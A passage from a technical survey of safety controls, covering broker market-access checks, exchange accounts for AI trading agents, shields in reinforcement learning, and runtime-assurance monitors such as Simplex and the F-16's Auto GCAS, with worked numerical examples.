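Firms still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of the regulator's 2026 findings, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, relied on several separate control systems without considering the total, or exempted certain types of order from price checks. Some let exchanges choose their limits. Others lacked adequate procedures for restoring a limit after a temporary increase. FINRA recommends a second source of prices in case the first is missing, which could have helped at Citigroup. It also wants staff to record why they released an order that hit a soft block, and a supervisor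 to review those reasons.

### Accounts for AI agents

In 2026 several trading platforms began letting customers connect AI agents to live accounts. Robinhood did so in late May. Its customers can put a set amount of money in a separate account and let an agent trade with it without approving each order. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. Binance (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange, launched Agent OS on 20 August to connect agents to its trading services.

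Binance's documentation describes a sub-account for the agent that starts empty and that only the user can fund. The agent can trade there, including in futures and with borrowed money, but it can't withdraw money or use the main account's funds. An emergency stop disconnects every agent and cancels its orders and positions, but none of these controls limits losses directly. The technology site tbreak confirms that trading on the exchange has no separate cap. Binance also has a wallet for agents, which does have daily limits, such as $50,000 for currency swaps. Users are advised to deposit only what they are willing to let the agent trade.

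An agent can lose no more than its deposit if it buys coins outright and the user never adds more money. With futures or borrowed money, that limit holds only if the exchange closes losing positions in time or absorbs any shortfall. If an agent uses a $1,000 deposit to hold a $10,000 position, a 10% fall in price uses up the deposit, and a sudden 15% fall loses $1,500. Leverage limits reduce this risk, and Bybit, another exchange, lets owners set them for their agents' accounts. Kraken's *MCP server*, which connects agents to the exchange, is more restrictive by default, allowing only market data, a read-only view of the account and practice trading.

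Binance also promises in its documentation that the user confirms every order first. However, the agent itself restates the order and waits for a yes, so this check is not independent of the agent. Users can also let the agent trade without approval, according to *Binance дозволяє ШІ ботам торгувати криптовалютами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on a TechCrunch interview with the company. Even when a person does approve each order, the approval, like Citigroup's soft blocks, offers protection only if the person reads what they are approving.

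For US shares, Rule 15c3-5 covers orders from software as well as from people, so an agent's orders have to pass the broker's checks. But the rule is meant to protect brokers and markets, so an agent could lose all of a customer's $5,000 through a series of small, fully paid trades without coming near a limit.

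## Shields that remove unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

A shield blocks an action that looks harmless now if the action could leave the agent with no safe choice later. A limit on the size of an order doesn't take account of such consequences. A program usually computes the shield once, from a model of the environment, as a table of the safe actions in each state.

Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over thousands of steps the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward. An agent given a negative reward for crashing learns to avoid crashes only after it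 has crashed, usually many times. These crashes do no harm in a simulator, but they may destroy a real robot.

### A game against the environment

To compute a shield, the designer models the task as a safety game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, the environment responds with any outcome that the disturbance set allows, and this repeats forever. The agent wins if the game never leaves the acceptable states. The game contains no probabilities, so the agent must allow for the worst response at every step.

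A short algorithm finds the states from which the agent can win:

1. Start with all the acceptable states.
2. Delete every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The remaining states form the largest safe set. The agent can stay in it forever, as long as the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the set.

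In a small example, an agent controls the valve of a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 5. In each step, an open valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open for at least two steps once the agent opens it. The state therefore has to include both the water level and whether the valve is closed, just opened (so it must stay open for one more step), or open and free to close. With five acceptable levels and three valve conditions, there are 15 acceptable states.

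The first round deletes two of them. If the valve has just opened and the level is already 4 or 5, the valve must stay open and the tank can overflow. The second round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops with 13 states. The shield then allows these actions:

| Level | Valve closed | Valve just opened | Valve open for two steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Keep open | Keep open |
| 2 | Keep closed | Keep open | Keep open or close |
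| 3 | Keep closed | Keep open | Keep open or close |
| 4 | Keep closed | (deleted) | Close |
| 5 | Keep closed | (deleted) | Close |

When the valve is closed at level 2 or 3, a one-step check would allow the agent to open it, because the level can rise only to 4 or 5 in that step. The shield forbids opening the valve because the level can reach 6 or 7 in the second step. If the valve has already been open for two steps, the agent may keep it open at level 3, since it can close the valve one step later.

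If the upper limit were 4 instead of 5, the algorithm would delete all the states within five rounds. A closed valve can drain the tank to level 1. The agent must then open it, and two steps can raise the level to 5, above the limit. So no controller can guarantee that this smaller tank stays within its limits. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) explains that in any finite safety game, no winning strategy exists if the starting state is outside the safe set. It describes the same calculation in reverse, starting from the unacceptable states and adding those from which the environment can force the system into them. This takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves between them.

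### Shields before and after the agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a larger tank as its main example. The tank holds 100 litres, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could remove 3 litres.

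The agent's task was to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible. Energy use depended on the water level, but the agent was not given this relationship, and the shield didn't require it. A shield requires only an abstraction, which is a simplified description of the environment with finitely many states. The abstraction must include everything that can happen in the real environment. If it also includes things that can't happen, the shield may block harmless actions, but the guarantee still holds.

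The designer can put the shield before or after the agent. A shield before the agent removes unsafe actions from the agent's options, and the agent picks from the rest. The learning algorithm must therefore be able to handle a changing set of options. A shield after the agent lets it pick any action and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. This design works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

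When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from its original proposal. The designer can punish the proposal or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If the proposal receives that reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, so that the shield could choose the highest-ranked safe one.

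They tested shields in four settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. On one grid it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and on the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. Only robots without a shield broke the rules. On the grid with the opponent, the only robot to find the best route had a shield, ranked three actions at a time and received no punishment for blocked ones.
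- **A simulated car.** The car learned to drive around a block. Its shield used only one fact, which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end.
- **The Atari game Seaquest.** The shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke these rules, and its score was about the same as without a shield.
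- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

All of these were simulations, and the abstractions of the grid worlds were exact. The results therefore show that shields work with a correct model, but provide little evidence about how they perform with a faulty one.

An agent trained with a shield may not be safe without it, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. But in most experiments, policies learned with a shield were less safe than policies learned without one. This happened even when the agents received negative rewards for blocked actions.

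### Limiting the probability of harm

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the chance. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested one on an agent crossing a slippery grid with a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the agent's actions when the agent optimized only for reward.

A probabilistic shield sets a limit on the chance of harm instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

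risk(s, a) = the sum, over every next state s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s′ that any policy can achieve. The shield allows the action if its risk is no more than a threshold. If every action is above the threshold, it allows only the least risky ones.

Like the bound B, this formula assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With a threshold of zero, this assumption causes no problem, because a safe action always leads to a state with another safe action. With a higher threshold, the agent can take a new risk at every step. Suppose a robot walks along an icy path beside a cliff. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can leave the path at any time. Every step passes a 1% threshold, but a robot that takes 100 steps has a 63%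 chance of falling.

So a shield that checks each step separately gives no guarantee about the whole journey. A better shield would keep track of the risks that the agent has already taken, but Heck and colleagues prove that even this kind of shield cannot both enforce a limit on risk and leave alone every policy that stays within it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into either the left or the right corridor. Each corridor has a safe route and a route that is certain to end in a crash, and the limit on the chance of a crash is 50%. A robot that would take the dangerous route in only one of the corridors is within the limit, but a robot that would take it in both is not. The shield's decision can depend only on the corridor that the robot has entered, not on what the robot would have done in the other one. If the shield allows the dangerous route in both corridors, a robot that would take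 it in both will crash every time. If it blocks the route in either corridor, it interferes with a robot that would have taken the route only there and so was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore give up some permissiveness. Their method starts with the strict shield and goes through a log of the agent's choices, adding each one to the allowed list only if the worst behaviour the enlarged list permits is still within the limit. An online version does this after each run with that run's choices, so it blocks a new risky choice at first but may allow it from the next run onwards. It can't update during a run, because it would approve the dangerous route in whichever corridor the robot entered.

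The table shows results for two agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. One managed the power of a battery-operated device, and the other delivered goods by drone.

| Shield | Power: chance of failure (limit 5%) | Power: actions allowed | Drone: chance of failure (limit 20%) | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every risk | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Checks each step separately | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
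| Built from a log | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built between runs | 4.7% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

In both tasks, the shield that checked each step separately blocked nothing, so the agent failed as often as one without a shield. The shield built from a log used the whole allowance and, in the drone task, let through three times as many actions as the strict shield. The online version handled at least 700 checks a second, even in a model with 87,000 states. But its limit applies to each run separately, so a drone with a 20% limit could still crash on about 20 of 100 deliveries.

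### A budget for risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the two-corridor problem by requiring more information from the agent. The agent starts with a budget equal to the allowed probability of harm. At every step, it picks an action and assigns an amount of the budget to each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these amounts, weighted by each state's probability, is no more than the current budget. In this average, a state in which harm has already happened counts as 100%.

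Suppose the limit is 10% and an action has a 4% chance of causing a crash. If the remaining budget after a safe outcome is y, then

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × y ≤ 10%

so y can be at most 6.25%. A second action with the same risk would reduce the budget to about 2.3%, and the shield would refuse a third. In the corridor example, the robot would have to commit its whole budget to one corridor before the coin toss, and the shield would then hold it to the safe route in the other. Under mild assumptions, every policy that this shield allows is safe, and every safe policy remains available to the agent. This doesn't contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields see only what the agent has done so far and what it proposes now.

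The budget calculation needs probabilities, which designers rarely know exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each probability by trying each action many times in a simulator. For example, if an action causes no crash in 1,000 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a crash runs from 0 to about 0.37%. The shield then assumes the most harmful probabilities within these ranges. This makes it robust, meaning that its guarantee holds for every set of probabilities in the ranges.

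The experiments covered video streaming, a grid world and the game Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 trials per action in each state. The overall confidence level was 95%, which leaves up to a 5% chance that some true probability lies outside its range. The robust shields met their safety limits. Shields that used a single estimate of each probability often failed with small or moderate numbers of trials, since ten trials without a crash give an estimated risk of zero. With very few trials, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, too few to confirm a low failure rate, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

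### Opponents

Probabilities poorly describe an opponent who adapts to the agent. Pranger and Könighofer's free software, tempestpy, can compute a shield for an environment with both chance and opponents, under the assumption that the opponents always make the most harmful move. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

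In a second test, an agent walked over slippery tiles near lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept it almost entirely out of the lava, while an agent without a shield continued to fall in. The software connects to standard tools for reinforcement learning and writes the model automatically for its own grid worlds, but the user has to supply the model for any other environment.

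Assuming that an attacker can do anything may leave the agent with no safe set. Hsain and Almuhammadi let the designer write a second specification for what the attacker can do, such as a limit on its resources. They prove that restricting the attacker can only enlarge the safe set or leave it unchanged. A designer can therefore make a system look safer simply by assuming a weaker attacker.

They applied this method to five versions of a computer network under attack and found that a safe defence existed for all five. When they trained attackers and defenders against each other, an average of 80.7% of the machines stayed clean in one version but only 22.7% in another. The defenders never broke the specification in either version, but it didn't require them to keep most machines clean.

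### Too many states

The algorithm is fast for each state, but the number of states grows exponentially, as it does in other exact methods for computing safe sets. For example, four robots on a grid of 100 squares have 100 million possible combinations of positions. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

One remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, as the car's shield did by including only the nearby walls. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for states that it could reach soon. A service robot in a corridor, for example, doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end, so the program can check the options before then. But the calculation may not finish in time, so the robot must be able to wait. It also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so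 the agent may end up in a state where every action is dangerous.

Many physical systems have infinitely many states, because speed and position vary continuously. A program can divide the possible values into cells and treat each cell as one state, but it must then compute where every point in a cell can lead. For many such systems, no algorithm can always do this exactly. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that tests a finite number of points in each cell, so it could miss a dangerous point between them. Engineers often use barrier functions instead, which are formulas that mark the edge of a safe set.

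### States the agent can't see

The shields described so far are given the current state. If a robot has poor sensors, the shield has to keep a list of every state the robot might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A model with 10 states has 1,023 possible lists. One with 65 states has about 37 billion billion, although many of them may never occur.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reports how long it took to compute shields for mazes in which the agent can tell only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. The shield took 18 seconds for a maze with 65 states and an hour and 45 minutes for one with 257. With 401 states, the program ran out of time.

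They then divided the maze into parts and computed a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check moves out of it. When the agent might be in more than one part, it may take only actions that the shields for all those parts allow. Computing the shields for the 401-state maze this way took 27 minutes. In another task, in which the agent had to intercept a moving robot, the method handled 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest model for which a single shield had worked.

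### Transitions missing from the model

These guarantees depend on the model including every transition that can really happen. Suppose the small tank develops a leak, so that a closed valve can lower the level by 2. When the valve is closed at level 2, the shield only allows the agent to keep it closed, and the tank can then run dry in a single step. If the leak is added to the model, the algorithm deletes every state, leaving no shield, because no controller can keep the leaking tank safe.

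The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state", where the agent counts as having won whatever it does next, so the shield allows every action. This is logically correct, since the guarantee covers only environments that match the abstraction, but in practice the agent loses its protection just when something unexpected has happened. A designer could use the same event to trigger an alarm or a fallback, much as the quadrotor retreated when the observed disturbance did not match the assumed one.

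A wrong model can also make a shield too strict. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a shield may then block useful behaviour or prevent the agent from ever finishing its task. The paper's method changes the shield's assumptions about its environment when the environment violates them, and reports which ones it weakened and why.

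When no model is available, a program can try to learn one from the agent's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that builds a model during training and regularly updates the shield. The shield blocks actions that resemble earlier mistakes but allows untried ones so that the agent can explore. This greatly reduced the number of undesired events in the paper's experiments, but the agent still has to make some mistakes before the shield can prevent similar ones.

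More data can't fully solve the problem either, because no number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note. Even after 1,000 trials with the same result, the probability range for any other outcome still reaches about 0.37%. A designer can rule out a transition only by assuming that every real transition has some minimum probability, such as 1%. For the small tank, a 1% minimum would mean assuming that any leak shows up at least once every hundred steps on average.

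## Backup manoeuvres and reachable sets in aircraft, robots and cars

A shield's table can't list every state of a car, so engineers usually guard a vehicle by first choosing a backup manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe, such as braking to a stop. They then let an unverified controller drive for as long as that manoeuvre would still work. This arrangement is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex design.

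### The Simplex design

A Simplex system contains two controllers and a monitor. One controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot. The other controller is a simple fallback. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe a monitor that repeats these steps in every control interval:

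1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict its state after one interval of that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command passes unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the fallback's command replaces it.

The fallback still works from any state in the safe set, so the monitor can always refuse the next command. A monitor that checked only the present state would act one interval too late.

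Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² for an interval of 0.1 seconds. The fallback is to brake at 8 m/s². During the interval the car covers

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 metres

and reaches 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 20.3² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25.8 metres, so the car needs about 27.8 metres in all. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the monitor allows the command. At 26 metres it refuses and brakes at once, which takes 25 metres and leaves one to spare.

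On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the same command needs about 43.2 metres. A monitor that still assumes 8 m/s² would allow it with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Even if the car then braked immediately and as hard as it could, it would hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s, or 41 km/h. A monitor that always assumes 5 m/s² avoids this crash, but on a dry road it refuses the command at 40 metres, where the car has plenty of room. Brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond add about 4 metres to the distance needed on either road.

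### Computing the safe set in advance or testing it on the move

For this car, the safe set has a formula, so the monitor only has to plug in the speed and distance. For other vehicles, a program can compute the set before the journey and store it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) did this for a delivery robot with two state variables, its distance from the planned path and its heading relative to that path. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. The monitor then took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average.

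The alternative is to compute nothing in advance and simulate the fallback from each predicted state until the vehicle reaches a state where it can remain indefinitely. Ravaioli and colleagues call a safe set explicit if it is stored and implicit if it is tested by simulation.

Simulation covers only the current situation, which makes it practical for vehicles with many state variables, but it has to finish within the control interval. It also tests only the chosen fallback. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still swerve around it fails a test based on braking, so the monitor steps in earlier than it needs to.

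### How Auto GCAS keeps an F-16 off the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this idea to fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* describes a monitor that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with an on-board database of ground heights, and triggers an escape manoeuvre if a collision is highly likely. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the maker of the F-16, describes the manoeuvre as a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system starts the manoeuvre at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

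The height needed for the escape resembles a stopping distance. Suppose a jet dives at 60 degrees and 700 feet per second, and its speed stays constant. A pull-up at 5 g follows a curve with a radius of at most

700² / (4 × 32.2) ≈ 3,800 feet

where 32.2 feet per second squared is the acceleration due to gravity, which cancels one of the five g at the bottom of the curve. From a 60-degree dive, the jet loses half that radius, about 1,900 feet, before it is level. If the roll takes 1.5 seconds, the jet loses another 900 feet first. The escape therefore has to begin about 2,800 feet above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the navigation and the map.

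In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in an Air Force magazine, he was less than four seconds from death. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin says the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

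Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions." The first means the system must never lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second means it must not interrupt pilots who are flying low, attacking ground targets or keeping close formation. Because preventing collisions comes last, Auto GCAS intervenes only when a crash is highly likely. A strict worst-case gate would intervene whenever a crash was possible, which would happen constantly while a pilot flew fast through a valley.

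This choice sacrifices some protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. By late 2010 the developers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.2%, and test flights can't include every way a pilot might get into trouble.

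The laboratory's undated page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch told a conference that it had saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service.

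A small private aircraft, unlike a fighter, may be unable to climb steeply enough to clear a hill ahead. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes a version that constantly calculates three escape paths: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. Near steep terrain, a turn often works where a climb doesn't. Extra fallbacks also reduce unnecessary interventions, because the monitor can wait until the last of them is about to fail. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates how well a NASA version for small aircraft avoids terrain (protection) and how often it intervenes unnecessarily (nuisance).

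### Reachable sets

A single predicted path leaves out disturbances. A gust or a slippery road can push a vehicle away from it, so a worst-case monitor needs the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given moment under any disturbance in W. Take the car at 20 m/s again, and suppose it brakes immediately, at a rate somewhere between 5 and 8 m/s²:

| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance covered |
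|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 m/s | 0 m |
| 1 second | 12–15 m/s | 16–17.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 4–10 m/s | 24–30 m |
| At rest | 0 m/s | 25–40 m |

The monitor accepts the fallback only if none of these ranges reaches the obstacle, so the obstacle must be more than 40 metres away. The uncertainty about distance grows from 1.5 metres after one second to 15 metres by the time the car stops.

The ends of each range are easy to find when a car brakes in a straight line. When a vehicle turns, the reachable set becomes a tilted or curved region, and a program has to enclose it in a simpler shape that includes some impossible states. It encloses the result again at each later step, and the errors build up, which engineers call the wrapping effect. For example, if a program rotates a square by 45 degrees and draws an upright square around it, the new square has twice the area. After ten such steps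 the area is 1,024 times the original, although the true region hasn't grown. The bound remains valid, but it soon becomes too loose to be useful.

Better shapes reduce this problem. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes, which are shapes made by stretching and slanting a box. They simulated seven robots whose positions and speeds made up 28 state variables. With small disturbances at every step, a laptop computed the reachable sets for the whole plan in about 2 milliseconds. The robots' motion followed simple linear equations. As Jäger and colleagues point out, tight methods for vehicles with nonlinear equations are usually too slow to run while the vehicle is moving, so engineers commonly run them in advance.

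### The Hamilton-Jacobi method

The car's reachable set depends on a fallback that someone has chosen. The Hamilton-Jacobi method computes the best possible fallback, along with the largest safe set. In effect, it solves the safety game used to build a shield, but in continuous time. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to an obstacle, with negative values for a collision. Let V(x, t) be the smallest margin between time t and the horizon T, starting from x, when the vehicle's control maximises that margin and the disturbance minimises it. Starting from x at time t, the vehicle can stay safe until T exactly when V(x, t) is zero or more.

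At the horizon, V(x, T) = l(x). A program works backwards from there by solving

min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

where u is the vehicle's command, d is the disturbance at that moment, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present margin. The second keeps V constant along the path that results when both sides play their best, for as long as the worst moment still lies ahead.

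For a car that brakes at between 5 and 8 m/s², the solution is the stopping-distance formula with a deceleration of 5 m/s², so the square of the speed may be at most 10 times the distance. Fisac and colleagues used the same method for the quadrotor that learned to fly near the ground.

Solving the equation usually requires a grid over all the state variables. The car has only two, but the F-16 model that Mehmood and colleagues used has 16. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10³² points, and one with only ten values for each would still have 10¹⁶. Exact solutions are therefore limited to simple vehicles or simplified models of complicated ones.

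### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor either passes a command or hands over to the fallback, so a command that is slightly too fast can trigger an emergency stop. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. This is a formula h(x) that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside. For the car with good brakes, a suitable choice is

h = distance to the obstacle − speed² / (2 × 8)

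which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The filter then requires that

ḣ(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under command u, and γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so the vehicle can't leave the safe set.

Many commands may satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposal:

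minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0

In the systems that Ravaioli and colleagues study, the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, so the inequality is also linear in u. A program can then solve the problem quickly with quadratic programming, a standard method.

For the car at 20 m/s, the distance shrinks by 20 metres per second, and each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration makes h fall faster by another 2.5. With γ = 2 per second, the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.8h − 8. If the controller keeps proposing an acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter gives these results:

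| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | +4 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 5 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

The Simplex monitor would have let the car accelerate at 30 metres and then braked hard, whereas the filter starts braking gently at a greater distance. A larger γ delays the correction. With γ = 10, the car may accelerate at 3 m/s² until h falls to 2.75 metres, which is almost exactly where the Simplex monitor would step in. With γ = 20, the filter is no longer safe for this car, because it checks the inequality only once every 0.1 seconds. It would allow the acceleration when h is 1.4 metres, and by the end of the interval h would be about −1.4 metres.

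The designer must choose h carefully. If h is the distance, ḣ depends only on the speed, so the inequality does not include the present command. Ravaioli and colleagues solve this by deriving further inequalities from the rates of change until the command appears. Their free software does this calculus automatically, and they demonstrate it in a simulation where several spacecraft inspect another without hitting it.

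Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses of these filters. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. Two constraints can also conflict. If a car has to brake for an obstacle but keep its speed because a lorry is close behind, no command satisfies both. Finding a valid h for nonlinear systems with limits on their commands is still an open problem.

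### A fallback that nobody has verified

An ordinary Simplex system needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for complicated vehicles nobody may know how to do that. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement in what they call the Black-Box Simplex Architecture. Their monitor always keeps one complete plan that it has already checked:

1. The main controller proposes the next command.
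2. A second controller extends the command into a complete plan that should end in a permanently safe state.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If every state on the way is acceptable and the final one is permanently safe, the new plan replaces the saved one.
4. The vehicle carries out the next command of whichever plan is now saved.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the old plan. Safety follows by induction, because the first plan is safe and the monitor replaces it only with other safe plans. The proof relies on the monitor, the first plan and the model of the vehicle, so it holds even if either controller is wrong.

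The main test simulated F-16s starting evenly spaced around a circle, up to 90,000 feet across, and all flying towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The second controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for two aircraft, so it could give bad advice with larger groups. In the first saved plan, every aircraft flew in clockwise circles forever. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the usual threshold for a near collision.

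| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent all of them on long detours. The monitor let them fly much straighter, so in this case a gate that looked further ahead interfered less. When there were 15 aircraft, they formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

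A margin of half a foot means little outside a simulation, because the model was exact, included no wind or sensor errors, and had a single monitor choosing the commands for every aircraft. Simulation speed would also be a problem. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and new commands were due every two seconds, so if it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead before each deadline. A late check would be safe, but the aircraft would keep following old plans and might circle for a long time.

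### Errors in the model and the sensors

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of a slightly wrong model. Their delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as it would on a pavement, while the researchers repeatedly reversed its steering commands. They first simulated the robot with the same equations that the monitor used. Predicting a single 0.05-second interval was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and the largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres.

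They then tried a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors, and finally the real robot. The table shows the largest deviation on circular tracks:

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The method that kept the robot within its limit in the first simulation let the real robot go more than 11 metres off course. Predicting further ahead under the proposed command made the monitor switch to the fallback earlier, which compensated for the physics missing from the model. But the researchers found how far ahead to predict by trial and error, so no proof covers a different surface or a heavier load. They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the model instead.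 In three runs on a final urban track, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot was driven by a neural network and stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The monitor intervened about once per run.

The monitor had to estimate from sensor data how sharply the path curved, because the safe set depended on it. An estimate from many points along the path could miss a sudden bend, and the monitor would then allow a dangerous command. An estimate from only a few points reacted to noise and triggered the fallback unnecessarily. The researchers used many points on the real robot, accepting some risk of missed bends in return for fewer false alarms.

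A designer can include known sensor errors in the bound. Suppose the car's speed reading may be 0.5 m/s too low and its distance reading one metre too high. The accelerating car then needs a measured distance of about 30.1 metres instead of 27.8. This works for errors of limited size, but it can't protect the car from an obstacle its sensors miss.

### Other road users

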